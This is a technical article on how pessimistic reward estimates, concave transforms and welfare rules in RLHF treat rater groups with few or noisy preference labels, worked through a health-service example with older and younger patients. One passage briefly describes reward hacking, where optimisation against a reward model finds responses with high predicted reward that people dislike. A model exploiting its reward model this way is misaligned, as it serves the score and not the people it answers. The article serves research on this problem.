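# How pessimistic reward estimates treat groups with little preference data

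## Reward models, groups of raters and pessimism

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its responses. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, then adjust the language model to give responses with high predicted rewards. The standard version assumes that all raters share one set of preferences, but their preferences often differ, and some groups often supply far more of the choices than others.

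Suppose a health service wants one assistant to answer all its patients' questions. It collects 2,500 labels from younger patients and 25 from older ones, where each label records a rater's choice between two responses to the same prompt. The younger patients prefer answers that set out every option, while the older patients seem to prefer answers that open with a recommendation, though 25 labels are limited evidence. Many training methods guard against rough estimates by scoring each response at the low end of its plausible range, which lowers the older patients' scores more than the younger patients'. The resulting assistant might neglect older patients, or it might avoid relying on a possible misreading of their 25 choices. We can't tell which without knowing what the scores measure and how training combines them.

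### How choices become rewards

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a number, its reward $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A reward gap of 0 gives the first response a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 15 of 25 raters choose the first response of a pair, the fitted gap is $\log(15/10)$, or about 0.41.

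Raters cannot compare every pair of responses that a language model might produce. Developers therefore take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the raters' choices between responses (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This reward model then assigns rewards to responses that no rater has compared, based on features they share with responses that raters did compare.

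The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves every predicted choice the same, and the labels cannot determine where zero lies. Analysts set the zero by convention, for instance by fixing one response's reward at zero, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) do in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. This causes no problem with a single group of raters. When two groups are fitted separately, each fit has its own arbitrary zero, and no label connects the two. The 2,500 labels place the younger patients' rewards relative to one another, and the 25 labels do the same for the older patients. If a response has a reward of 0.5 for both groups, the equality comes from the choice of zeros. Even within one group, some rewards may not be comparable. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), rewards are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons. If raters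 compare recipes only with recipes and letters only with letters, the labels do not determine the difference in reward between a recipe and a letter.

Inconsistent choices are also hard to interpret. Some models in the survey by Liu and colleagues multiply the reward gap by a reliability parameter, which is high for raters whose choices track their preferences closely. Choices alone determine only the product of the gap and the parameter, so the fitted gaps will be small both for a group whose raters click carelessly and for a group that cares little which response it gets.

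If the health service fitted one model to all 2,525 labels, older patients would supply 1% of the data. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, warns that a model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences. Pooling can fail even when the groups are the same size. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give an example in which half the population assigns three options rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. Pooled choices split evenly on every pair, so a single fitted model cannot identify the middle option as the compromise. They therefore record which group made each choice and estimate a reward function for each group.

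### Standard error and coverage

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its error. For one pair of responses compared $n$ times, with a share $p$ of raters choosing the first, the standard error of the fitted gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For the 15 of 25 older patients who chose the first response, the fitted gap and its standard error are both 0.41. If 1,500 of 2,500 younger patients make the same choice, the fitted gap is still 0.41, but its standard error is 0.04. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a hundred times as many labels cut it to a tenth. If older patients in general were evenly divided, a sample of 25 would still produce 15 or more votes for the first response about one time in five.

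That calculation is too favourable to the small group because it assigns all 25 labels to one pair. In practice the labels are spread over many prompts. The simplest reward models score each response with a weighted sum of features computed by a language model. LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, has 4,096 such features, according to Liu and colleagues. Each comparison provides information about one combination of features, so 25 comparisons cover at most 25 combinations, and the rest of the estimate of older patients' tastes comes from the modeller's assumptions. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) makes the general point that when a group has few labels, the data control the error only in the few directions those labels cover.

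A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Coverage is how much we can learn from the labels in a fixed dataset about the responses a policy would give. One common measure divides how often the policy gives a response by how often that response occurs in the data, and takes the largest such ratio, so a higher value means poorer coverage. If a policy gives one response half the time and that response makes up 1% of the data, the ratio for that response is 50. The same policy can have good coverage for younger patients and almost none for older ones.

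Coverage matters so much because the learning is offline, meaning that the dataset is complete before training starts and the learner cannot collect more. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the reason for learning offline that applies to the health service. Where patients, users or students are part of the environment, an algorithm that tries out bad decisions to learn from them can do real damage. Zhong and colleagues add that good human feedback is slow and expensive to collect.

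### Why designers adopt pessimism

Even if reward estimates are unbiased, and so too high about as often as too low, the highest of several is likely to be an overestimate. If older patients value ten responses equally, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard error of 0.4, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 0.6 on average. With a standard error of 0.04, the excess is about 0.06. Training a language model against a reward model is a similar search for high estimates over a much larger set of responses. Researchers call it reward hacking when this search finds responses that have high predicted reward but that people dislike, such as repetitive or overlong text.

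Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a single comparison can mislead the optimiser. The first of three options has a true reward of 1 and the other two have rewards of 0. Raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. In that one comparison, the rater picks the third option with probability 0.27. When this happens, the best-fitting reward for the third option is infinitely higher than for the first, and the optimiser chooses the third. The other 1,000 comparisons don't correct the error because none of them involves the third option. Ordinary training doesn't guard against this. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), both RLHF and its popular one-step variant, direct preference optimisation, treat the estimated reward as if it were perfect.

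Pessimism is the remedy: choose the policy that does best when rewards are set at the low end of what the data allow. Its simplest form uses a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a multiple of its standard error. Jiang and Xie explain why this works for a choice among a handful of options:

1. Suppose that every option's true reward is at least as high as its lower bound.
2. The pessimist picks the option with the highest lower bound, so the true reward of that option is at least the lower bound of the best option.
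3. The loss from not having picked the best option is therefore no larger than the distance between the best option's true reward and its own lower bound.

So a pessimistic method needs good data on the best option but very little on bad ones. A method that trusts its point estimates needs good data on every option, since a badly measured one can get the highest estimate by chance. If the best option has few labels, the distance in the third step is large and the pessimistic guarantee is weak. This limit matters for the older patients, who have few labels for nearly every option.

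*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to make reward estimates pessimistic using disagreement among several reward models. One takes the lowest of the models' scores, and the other takes their average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. For several groups of raters, Zhong and colleagues construct a confidence set around each group's fitted reward function and judge a policy by the least favourable combination of reward functions from those sets.

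### From several groups' rewards to one score

An assistant that serves two groups also needs a rule for trading one group's reward against the other's. Economists call such a rule a welfare function. Suppose the health service is choosing between three policies and, for now, that it knows the average reward of each policy to each group.

| Policy | Younger | Older | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
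| All options | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Advice first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The utilitarian rule adds the rewards and selects "All options". The Nash rule multiplies them and selects "Mixed". The max-min rule uses only the lower of the two rewards and selects "Advice first". Zhong and colleagues place all three in one family with a single adjustable exponent, and lowering the exponent makes low rewards count for more. They give every group equal weight, regardless of its number of labels or patients, and state that this is a normative choice.

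The Nash rule maximises a product of rewards, which is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm is a concave transform, a function with diminishing returns that designers apply to rewards before adding them up. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1.0.

The Bradley–Terry model permits adding 1 to all the older patients' rewards, since this changes no predicted choice. The products then become 1.10, 0.91 and 0.56, and the minimums become 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. The Nash and max-min rules both switch to "All options", the policy that older patients like least, while the utilitarian rule's choice stays the same. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep the values positive, as the product requires, and note that a different constant may favour a different policy. Their guarantees hold only for the constant they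 fixed in advance. This is a problem for any rule meant to protect the group with the lowest reward, because which group that is depends partly on where each group's zero is set.

### Three meanings of "minority"

Writers on this subject use "minority" for a group with few people in the population, a group with few labels in the data, and a group that gets a low reward from the policy. A group can be a minority in one of these senses and not in the others. Older patients might be 40% of the people who use the health service but supply only 1% of the labels. If they like the same answers as younger patients, the assistant will still suit them. Younger patients could do badly under a rule that favours "Advice first", even though they supply many more labels.

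*PAFO* uses "minority" for users with little support in the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish a "statistical minority", which is small in the data, from a "reward minority", which has the lowest reward, and focus on groups that are both. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on demographic targets for generated content, cautions that a numerically small group may suffer no structural disadvantage, while a large one may face institutional exclusion.

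A sparse group is a group of raters with few or inconsistent labels in the dataset, whatever its share of the population. The worst-off group is the one with the lowest reward under a given policy. Anyone with the dataset can find the groups with few labels by counting, but finding the worst-off group requires a policy, estimated rewards and a decision about where to set zero on each group's reward scale. The reward estimates are least reliable for sparse groups.

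### Caution about estimates and concern for inequality

A designer might apply a concave function to rewards either to favour people who have less or to avoid relying on numbers that may be wrong. The mathematics is the same in both cases, as economists have known since 1970, when the *Journal of Economic Theory* published Anthony Atkinson's article on inequality and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's article on risk in the same issue. *Introduction to inequality and risk* (Gajdos and Weymark, 2012) compares the two topics.

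If the concave function is the square root, an even chance of 1 or 9 has an average square root of 2, which is the square root of 4. A cautious evaluator therefore rates the gamble no higher than a guaranteed 4, although its mean is 5. The same calculation applies when one person has 1 and another has 9, so a planner who dislikes inequality rates this no higher than 4 for each. In both cases, the concave function penalises spread. More generally, Gajdos and Weymark report that, for distributions with the same mean, one is at least as risky as another, in the sense that it equals the other plus random noise, exactly when it is at least as unequal by Atkinson's criterion.

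Hahami and colleagues average a concave function over the possible values of a single response's reward. Their only motive is caution, and they make no comparison between people. Zhong and colleagues have both motives and handle them separately. They take a product across groups out of concern for the group with less, and they use confidence sets because the estimates are uncertain. A designer who skips the confidence sets and averages the logarithms of noisy reward estimates gets some of both effects, intentionally or not. They may have chosen the logarithm only because older patients stood to receive less, but it will also lower the older patients' scores because there were only 25 labels. Whether it should do so is an ethical question that the choice of function cannot settle.

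## How much a noisy estimate loses to a lower bound or a concave transform

A lower confidence bound and a concave transform both lower the scores of groups with little data, but by very different amounts. Suppose a group's reward from a response is the share of its members who would choose that response over a standard answer. If 1,500 of 2,500 younger patients and 15 of 25 older patients choose the response, the estimated reward $r$ is 0.6 for both groups.

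Each label is 1 or 0. When 60% of labels are 1s, the standard deviation of a single label is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}$, or about 0.5. Dividing this by the square root of the number of labels gives the standard error $s$ of the average, which is 0.01 for younger patients and 0.1 for older ones.

### Subtracting standard errors

The lower confidence bound is $r - c\,s$, where the designer picks the multiplier $c$. With $c = 2$, it subtracts 0.02 from the younger patients' reward and 0.20 from the older patients', leaving 0.58 and 0.40. If errors are normally distributed, the true reward falls below this bound about 2% of the time.

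In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) build this deduction into RLHF by subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty measure from each response's fitted reward. The measure is small when raters have already compared responses that differ in similar features, and large otherwise. Because labels determine only differences in reward, Xiong and colleagues measure uncertainty relative to a reference point, usually the average features of the original model's responses, and deduct nothing from a response that matches it exactly.

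A multiplier of 2 guards against error in one estimate chosen in advance. An optimiser searches over all responses, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. The multiplier in Xiong and colleagues' guarantee therefore grows with the square root of the number of features. With 4,096 features, the square root is 64, before other constants. For a group with 25 labels, a deduction as large as the guarantee requires could easily exceed the whole range of rewards.

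### Averaging a concave function

A concave function gets flatter as the reward rises, so an overestimate adds less to the score than an equal underestimate takes away. Suppose the function is the logarithm, the older patients' true reward is 0.6, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. The average of the two logarithms is $\log\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.7}$, or about $\log 0.592$. The noise therefore lowers the average score by as much as reducing an exact estimate from 0.6 to 0.592 would.

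This is a case of Jensen's inequality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates it with the square, a convex function, for which noise raises the average instead of lowering it. In the example, the square of the average is 1 and the average of the squares is 2, and the difference equals the variance. For a linear function the two are equal, so the utilitarian sum includes no deduction for noise.

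The size of the deduction for any smooth concave function $f$ follows in three steps:

1. Write the estimate as $\hat r$. Close to the true reward $r$, the function is approximately $f(\hat r) \approx f(r) + f'(r)(\hat r - r) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(r)(\hat r - r)^2$.
2. Average over the possible errors. If the estimate is unbiased, the middle term averages to zero, and the average squared error is $s^2$. What remains is $f(r) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(r)\,s^2$. Since $f''$ is negative for a concave function, the average falls short of $f(r)$ by $-\tfrac{1}{2} f''(r)\,s^2$, which is the Jensen gap.
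3. That gap is in units of $f$, such as logarithms. Dividing by the slope $f'(r)$ converts it into units of reward.

$$\text{deduction} \approx \frac{s^2}{2} \cdot \frac{-f''(r)}{f'(r)}$$

For the logarithm, $f' = 1/r$ and $f'' = -1/r^2$, so the deduction is $s^2/(2r)$. The logarithm belongs to the Atkinson family, $f(r) = r^{1-\varepsilon}/(1-\varepsilon)$, in which a higher $\varepsilon$ gives more weight to low rewards. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the plain sum, and the logarithm is the limiting case at $\varepsilon = 1$. The deduction for the family is $\varepsilon s^2/(2r)$.

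| Deduction from a reward of 0.6 | Younger (2,500 labels) | Older (25 labels) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, $c = 2$ | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Square root, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 100 |
| Logarithm, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.00008 | 0.008 | 100 |
| Atkinson, $\varepsilon = 5$ | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 100 |

The lower bound's deduction is proportional to the standard error, and the concave transform's deduction is proportional to its square. A hundredfold difference in labels therefore becomes a tenfold difference in deductions under the bound and a hundredfold difference under the transform. Relative to the younger patients, the older patients fare worse under the logarithm, but in absolute terms they lose 24 times as much under the bound. The formula would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 24 to match the bound for older patients, and the approximation is unreliable at such values.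 Cousins (2021) notes in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* that analysts often keep $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. In that range, the older patients' deduction for noise is at most 0.008, far below the standard error of 0.1.

Max-min is an exception because the minimum of two rewards, though concave, has a sharp corner where they are equal, and the smooth approximation fails there. If both groups have a true reward of 0.6 and independent, bell-shaped errors, the lower estimate averages about 0.56. That loss of 0.04 is five times the loss under the logarithm and, like the lower bound's deduction, is proportional to the standard error. The loss disappears when the groups' true rewards are far apart. If the younger patients' true reward were 0.9, the older patients would have the lower estimate in nearly every dataset, and their errors would average out.

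### Two readings of the Jensen gap

The 0.008 can be either a bias over repeated samples or a deduction from one particular score.

Suppose the health service fits one reward, gets 0.6 for older patients, and takes its logarithm. The score is the logarithm of 0.6 regardless of how many labels produced the estimate. The Jensen gap appears only if we imagine repeatedly collecting 25 fresh labels and averaging the resulting scores. That average would fall below the logarithm of the true reward, although the score from any one dataset might be too high. Statisticians call this the bias of a plug-in estimate, which puts a fitted number into a formula as if it were exact. Cousins shows that estimated welfare can be biased in this way and still converge on the right answer as the data grow.

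Economists have the same problem when they measure inequality. In *Mind the Income Gap*, De Nicolò, Ferrante and Pacei (2021) study a measure equal to the logarithm of average income minus the average logarithm of income. In small samples, the logarithm of estimated average income is too low by about $V/(2\mu^2)$, where $V$ is the squared standard error and $\mu$ is average income. Multiplying this by $\mu$ to convert it to units of income gives the same expression as the logarithm's deduction above. The measure therefore understates inequality most where samples are smallest. De Nicolò and colleagues warn that an apparent difference in inequality between two places may come from their sample sizes.

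Now suppose the service keeps a range of plausible values for the older patients' reward, for instance by fitting several reward models. It takes the logarithm of each value and averages the results. If half the models give 0.5 and half give 0.7, the score is the same as for a reward known to be 0.592, slightly below the mean of 0.6. This deduction appears in the score from a single dataset, and its size depends on how uncertain the service is.

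A logarithm in the training objective may or may not penalize a sparse group's score for uncertainty, depending on whether the designer averaged before or after applying it. With several reward models, averaging the rewards before taking the logarithm removes the visible deduction, although the bias over repeated datasets remains.

*Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "Jensen gap" in a third sense, for an error that arises when a system trains on small batches of data under a max-min constraint. The sum of the batch objectives differs from the objective for the full dataset, and the difference grows as the batches get smaller and the number of groups increases. This error is unrelated to the number of labels and would arise even if every label were accurate.

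### Reward models that output a distribution

Hahami and colleagues make the visible deduction explicit. Their reward model gives a probability distribution over each response's reward, and they convert it into a single effective reward:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

One way to derive this is to imagine an adversary who can replace the model's distribution with a less favourable one but incurs a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from the original. The adversary's best choice shifts probability towards low rewards. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary barely changes the distribution, and the effective reward is close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest value that the distribution allows.

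If the errors are normally distributed, the effective reward is exactly the mean minus $s^2/(2\beta)$. This agrees with the general formula, because the concave function is $-e^{-r/\beta}$, for which $-f''/f'$ equals $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the younger patients lose 0.0005 and the older patients lose 0.05. With $\beta = 0.025$, the younger patients lose 0.002 and the older patients lose 0.20, as much as they lose under the lower bound.

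This deduction does not depend on $r$, unlike the logarithm's. Adding 1 to every reward adds 1 to every effective reward, so the arbitrary zero of the Bradley–Terry scale does not affect the deduction. Under the logarithm, the same shift would reduce the older patients' deduction from 0.008 to 0.003.

RLHF already has a parameter $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. Hahami and colleagues also use $\beta$ to set the deduction for uncertainty, but say that the two values need not be equal. Sharing one value matters for sparse groups, because a developer who weakens the penalty to let the model change more would also increase the deduction.

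The distribution usually comes from a handful of reward models. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%, according to Hahami and colleagues. Applying the exact formula to a small set of models also understates the deduction on average, because taking the logarithm of a noisy average introduces another Jensen gap. The shortcut for bell-shaped errors can instead overstate the deduction. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a reward of 1 and two give it 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives 0.16, while the shortcut gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores.

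All of this assumes that the models disagree more when they have less data. Hahami and colleagues stress that the variance is useful only if it tracks real uncertainty, and they cite evidence that reward models in an ensemble can fail in the same ways. If every model makes the same assumption about the older patients' tastes, the models will agree and the deduction will be close to zero, even with only 25 labels.

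### When the estimated reward is close to zero

The logarithm falls without limit as the reward approaches zero, so a small error there can outweigh everything else in the score. Cousins gives an example with two groups and Nash welfare, the square root of the product of the groups' average rewards. Everyone in the first group gets a reward of 1. Each member of the second gets 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so true welfare is $\sqrt p$. If we sample $m$ members of the second group, the chance that they all get 0 is $(1-p)^m$.

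With $p = 0.05$ and 25 samples, the chance of seeing no successes is about 28%. In those datasets, estimated welfare is zero however well the first group does, although true welfare is 0.22. The average estimate over all datasets is about 0.18. The average logarithm of estimated welfare is minus infinity, whereas the approximation $s^2/(2r)$ subtracts only 0.02 from the second group's reward. With 2,500 samples, the chance of seeing no successes is negligible.

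Cousins uses this example to show how much data Nash welfare can require. Estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence can take about 300 samples from the second group. When the groups have different weights, no fixed number of samples is enough for every case. Suppose the second group has 1% of the weight and a success rate of one in a million. True welfare is then 0.87, but a sample of 2,500 will almost always contain no successes and give an estimate of zero.

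A lower bound also has problems when few of the 25 labels are successes. If none is a success, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the method subtracts nothing from the estimate, even though this estimate is the least reliable. If one is a success, the estimate is 0.04 and its standard error is also about 0.04, so subtracting two standard errors gives a negative number, which has no logarithm. Cousins proves that putting each group's lower bound into a welfare function gives a valid lower bound on welfare, as long as we replace negative values with zero, but under the Nash rule a single zero makes the whole bound zero.

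Adding a constant to every reward, as Zhong and colleagues do, keeps the logarithm finite. But Cousins shows that as the constant grows, the rule approaches the plain average, which gives no extra weight to the group with lower reward. The constant that keeps a group with little data from being scored at zero therefore also reduces the extra weight the rule gives that group.

Cousins prefers to combine the groups' losses instead of their rewards, using rules that give extra weight to large losses. Under these rules, the error in the combined loss is never larger than the largest error in any group's estimated loss. But because the rules are convex, noise in the group estimates raises the estimated combined loss on average.

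### Inconsistent labels shrink the estimated differences

Inconsistent labels can leave a group with little usable preference data even when it has many labels. Suppose an older patient prefers one response to another with a true reward gap of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and so would choose it 73% of the time. Now suppose raters reverse 20% of labels at random by misreading the screen or clicking the wrong button. The preferred response then wins $0.8 \times 73\% + 0.2 \times 27\%$ of recorded choices, or about 64%. A model that treats the recorded labels as correct will fit a gap of 0.57.

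Collecting more labels of the same quality shrinks the standard error, but the estimate still converges to the wrong number. The distortion is also worse for strong preferences. A true gap of 3 becomes 1.22, and no preference can produce a fitted gap above 1.39, because at least 20% of labels will always point the other way. The fitted rewards may therefore be similar for an answer that would seriously harm older patients and one that would merely annoy them.

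A low reliability parameter, as in the models that Liu and colleagues survey, does less damage because it shrinks strong and weak preferences in the same proportion. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), halving every reward difference lowers a rater's 90% chance of choosing correctly to 75%.

Unlike the deductions above, flattening pulls differences towards zero, so it raises the estimated rewards of disliked responses as well as lowering those of preferred ones. It also makes each label less informative. According to *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), reversing a share $\varepsilon$ of labels at random multiplies the expected signal by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ without reducing the variance of each label. (This $\varepsilon$ is an error rate, not Atkinson's parameter.) If 20% of labels are reversed, the signal falls to 0.6 of its original strength. Precision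 grows with the square root of the number of labels, so 25 such labels are about as informative as 9 clean ones.

If we know the error rate, we can undo the flattening. In the running example, a true share of 0.6 would appear as 0.56. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6 recovers the true share. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the same idea to training. For each label, it combines the loss for the recorded choice with the loss for the opposite choice, then divides by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so that the effect of the errors cancels on average.

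The division also magnifies the noise. The older patients' standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.17, so the deduction under a bound with $c = 2$ rises from 0.20 to 0.33. The correction therefore raises the estimate from 0.56 to 0.60 but lowers its confidence bound from 0.36 to 0.27. The logarithm's deduction rises to 0.023.

The error rate is also hard to estimate from a small group. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that it is known. In practice they choose it by testing on held-out labels, and a group with 25 labels can spare few. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, instead estimate a reliability weight for each comparison, and their method can reverse a label that the fitted model strongly contradicts. To test this, they reversed 10–30% of the labels in a language model's training data, and the model's win rate did not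 fall as that share grew.

But they also prove a limit on what we can learn from one label. Even if we knew the true reward gap $d$ and reversals were as common as correct labels, the best possible guess about whether a given label had been reversed would be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a gap of 1. The method also needs most comparisons to be reliable and the first fit to point in the right direction. If the service pooled its 2,525 labels, that fit would mostly reflect younger patients. The method might then treat older patients' sincere disagreements as errors and reverse them.

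### Adding the gap back

The plug-in bias has a simple correction. We know roughly how far the average score falls below the right answer, so we can estimate that gap and add it back. For the logarithm, the corrected score is

$$\log \hat r + \frac{s^2}{2\hat r^2}$$

which raises the older patients' estimate from 0.600 to 0.608. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series*, analyse this method alongside two others that estimate the bias by recalculating the score on subsets of the data or on simulated datasets. If we are willing to assume a shape for the distribution, we can sometimes calculate the bias exactly, as *Closed-form formulas for the biases of the Theil and Atkinson index estimators* (2025) does for incomes that follow a gamma distribution.

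De Nicolò and colleagues tested their correction on Italian income data. They treated a national survey as the whole population and drew 1,000 small samples from it, with regional sample sizes averaging between 6 and 96 people. After they adjusted extreme incomes, the correction reduced the average underestimate of the Atkinson index with $\varepsilon = 1$ from 15.0% to 5.2%. But the typical size of the error rose slightly, from 40.9% to 42.8%. The correction removed most of the bias, but most of the error was random. The error for the older patients is also mostly random, since their bias of 0.008 is about a twelfth of their standard error.

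The correction works worst near zero, where the bias is largest. If no older patient chooses the response, both $\hat r$ and $s$ are 0, and the correction is undefined. Jiao and colleagues show that for functions that are very steep at zero, a fixed number of rounds of either resampling method does not make the worst-case bias shrink any faster as the sample grows. Their result covers the square root, the function in Cousins's two-group example.

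Repeating the correction many times can increase the bias. In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, with 20 observations and a function that never exceeds 0.5, the worst-case bias after infinitely many rounds would be about 47.6.

When the deduction instead comes from averaging over uncertainty, adding the gap back turns Hahami and colleagues' effective reward back into the mean, which cancels the caution that the designer chose $\beta$ to provide. A designer who wants to weigh low rewards more heavily without penalising uncertainty could average the plausible rewards first, then apply the logarithm and correct the small remaining bias.

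## When a lower score means less influence and when it means more

A deduction changes what an assistant does only if it changes which response scores highest, so we can't tell from its size alone whether it harms older patients. The effect depends on the welfare function and on how much the deduction varies across options. A group-wide deduction lowers a group's reward equally for every option, while an option-specific deduction lowers it more for options on which the group has fewer labels.

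Suppose the health service must choose between two responses, A and B. A group's reward is the share of its members who would choose the response over a standard answer. Younger patients value A at 0.8 and B at 0.6, and they have supplied enough labels for us to treat these figures as exact. Older patients, the sparse group, value A at 0.5 and B at 0.65. The table shows which response each welfare function selects when the service subtracts different amounts from the older patients' rewards, with the winning and losing scores in brackets.

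| Taken off A, off B | Older patients' rewards for A, B | Sum | Product (Nash) | Minimum (max-min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.65 | A (1.30 to 1.25) | A (0.40 to 0.39) | B (0.60 to 0.50) |
| 0.15, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.50 | A (1.15 to 1.10) | B (0.30 to 0.28) | B (0.50 to 0.35) |
| 0.05, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.40 | A (1.25 to 1.00) | A (0.36 to 0.24) | A (0.45 to 0.40) |
| 0.25, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.60 | B (1.20 to 1.05) | B (0.36 to 0.20) | B (0.60 to 0.25) |

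In each of the last three rows, the average deduction is 0.15. An even deduction moves the Nash rule from A to B, which older patients prefer. All three rules select B when most of the deduction falls on A. When most of it falls on B, all three select A, including max-min, which selected B without a deduction.

The third row goes against older patients because it reverses their ranking. They preferred B by 0.15, but B's score fell by 0.20 more than A's, so their lowered scores rank A above B, as younger patients' scores do. None of the three rules selects an option that scores lower for both groups, so none selects B.

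Lower confidence bounds can produce a group-wide deduction or an option-specific one. If older patients labelled each response 20 times, and chose A 10 times and B 13 times, subtracting two standard errors would take 0.22 off A's score and 0.21 off B's, which is almost a group-wide deduction. The deduction becomes option-specific when the labels are unevenly spread across the responses.

### Why a constant cancels in a sum

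If the service takes $d_A$ off the older patients' reward for A and $d_B$ off their reward for B, A's lead under the utilitarian sum is

$$(0.8 + 0.5 - d_A) - (0.6 + 0.65 - d_B) = 0.05 - (d_A - d_B)$$

Equal deductions cancel, however large they are. A stays ahead unless it loses over 0.05 more than B.

In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) show that the utilitarian sum is the only rule for ranking options by individuals' utilities that meets four conditions. The ranking of two options must not depend on a third. The ranking must respect unanimous preferences, and it must stay the same if individuals swap places. Finally, it must stay the same if we add a different constant to each individual's utilities or multiply everyone's by one common factor. If we treat each group as an individual, some group-wide deductions will change the ranking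 under any other rule that meets the first three conditions.

The constants may differ between individuals, but the factor must be the same for everyone. Inconsistent labels violate this requirement when they shrink one group's estimated differences but not the other's. Suppose older patients valued B at 0.75, so that the sum selected B by 1.35 to 1.30. Multiplying their rewards by 0.7 gives 0.35 for A and 0.525 for B, and the sum then selects A by 1.15 to 1.125. The Nash rule's choice doesn't change, because the 0.7 multiplies both products. Proportional shrinkage therefore reduces a sparse group's influence under the sum but not under the Nash rule, provided that the rewards shrink towards the zero point that the Nash rule uses.

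Constants also cancel during training. Developers usually maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they measure with a quantity called the KL divergence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the policy that solves this problem:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y')/\beta}}$$

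Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the total score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting $d$ from every score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{-d/\beta}$, so the probabilities do not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds even if $d$ differs from prompt to prompt, as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt. For example, suppose we are unsure what older patients want from answers about medication. Deducting the same amount from all such answers would have no effect.

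A deduction changes how often the trained model gives each response only if it differs between responses. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) subtract a separate uncertainty penalty $\kappa$ from each response's reward, which multiplies its probability by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$ before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the score is the sum of the two groups' rewards. The trained model gives A 62% of the time with either no deduction or 0.15 off both responses. It gives A 92% of the time with 0.05 off A and 0.25 off B, and 18% of the time with those deductions swapped.

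### Why a lower reward carries more weight under Nash

Switching from A to B raises the older patients' reward by 0.15 whether or not the service makes a group-wide deduction. But the Nash rule multiplies rewards, so the proportional gain matters. Without the deduction, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.65, or 30%, which does not make up for the younger patients' loss of 25% because $1.30 \times 0.75$ is less than 1. With a deduction of 0.15, it rises from 0.35 to 0.50, or 43%, which outweighs the loss because $1.43 \times 0.75$ is more than 1. The rule switches to B once the deduction exceeds 0.05.

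A small gain to a group is weighted by $1/r$, the slope of the logarithm. Under response A, the deduction raises the older patients' weight from 2 to 2.9 and leaves the younger patients' weight at 1.25.

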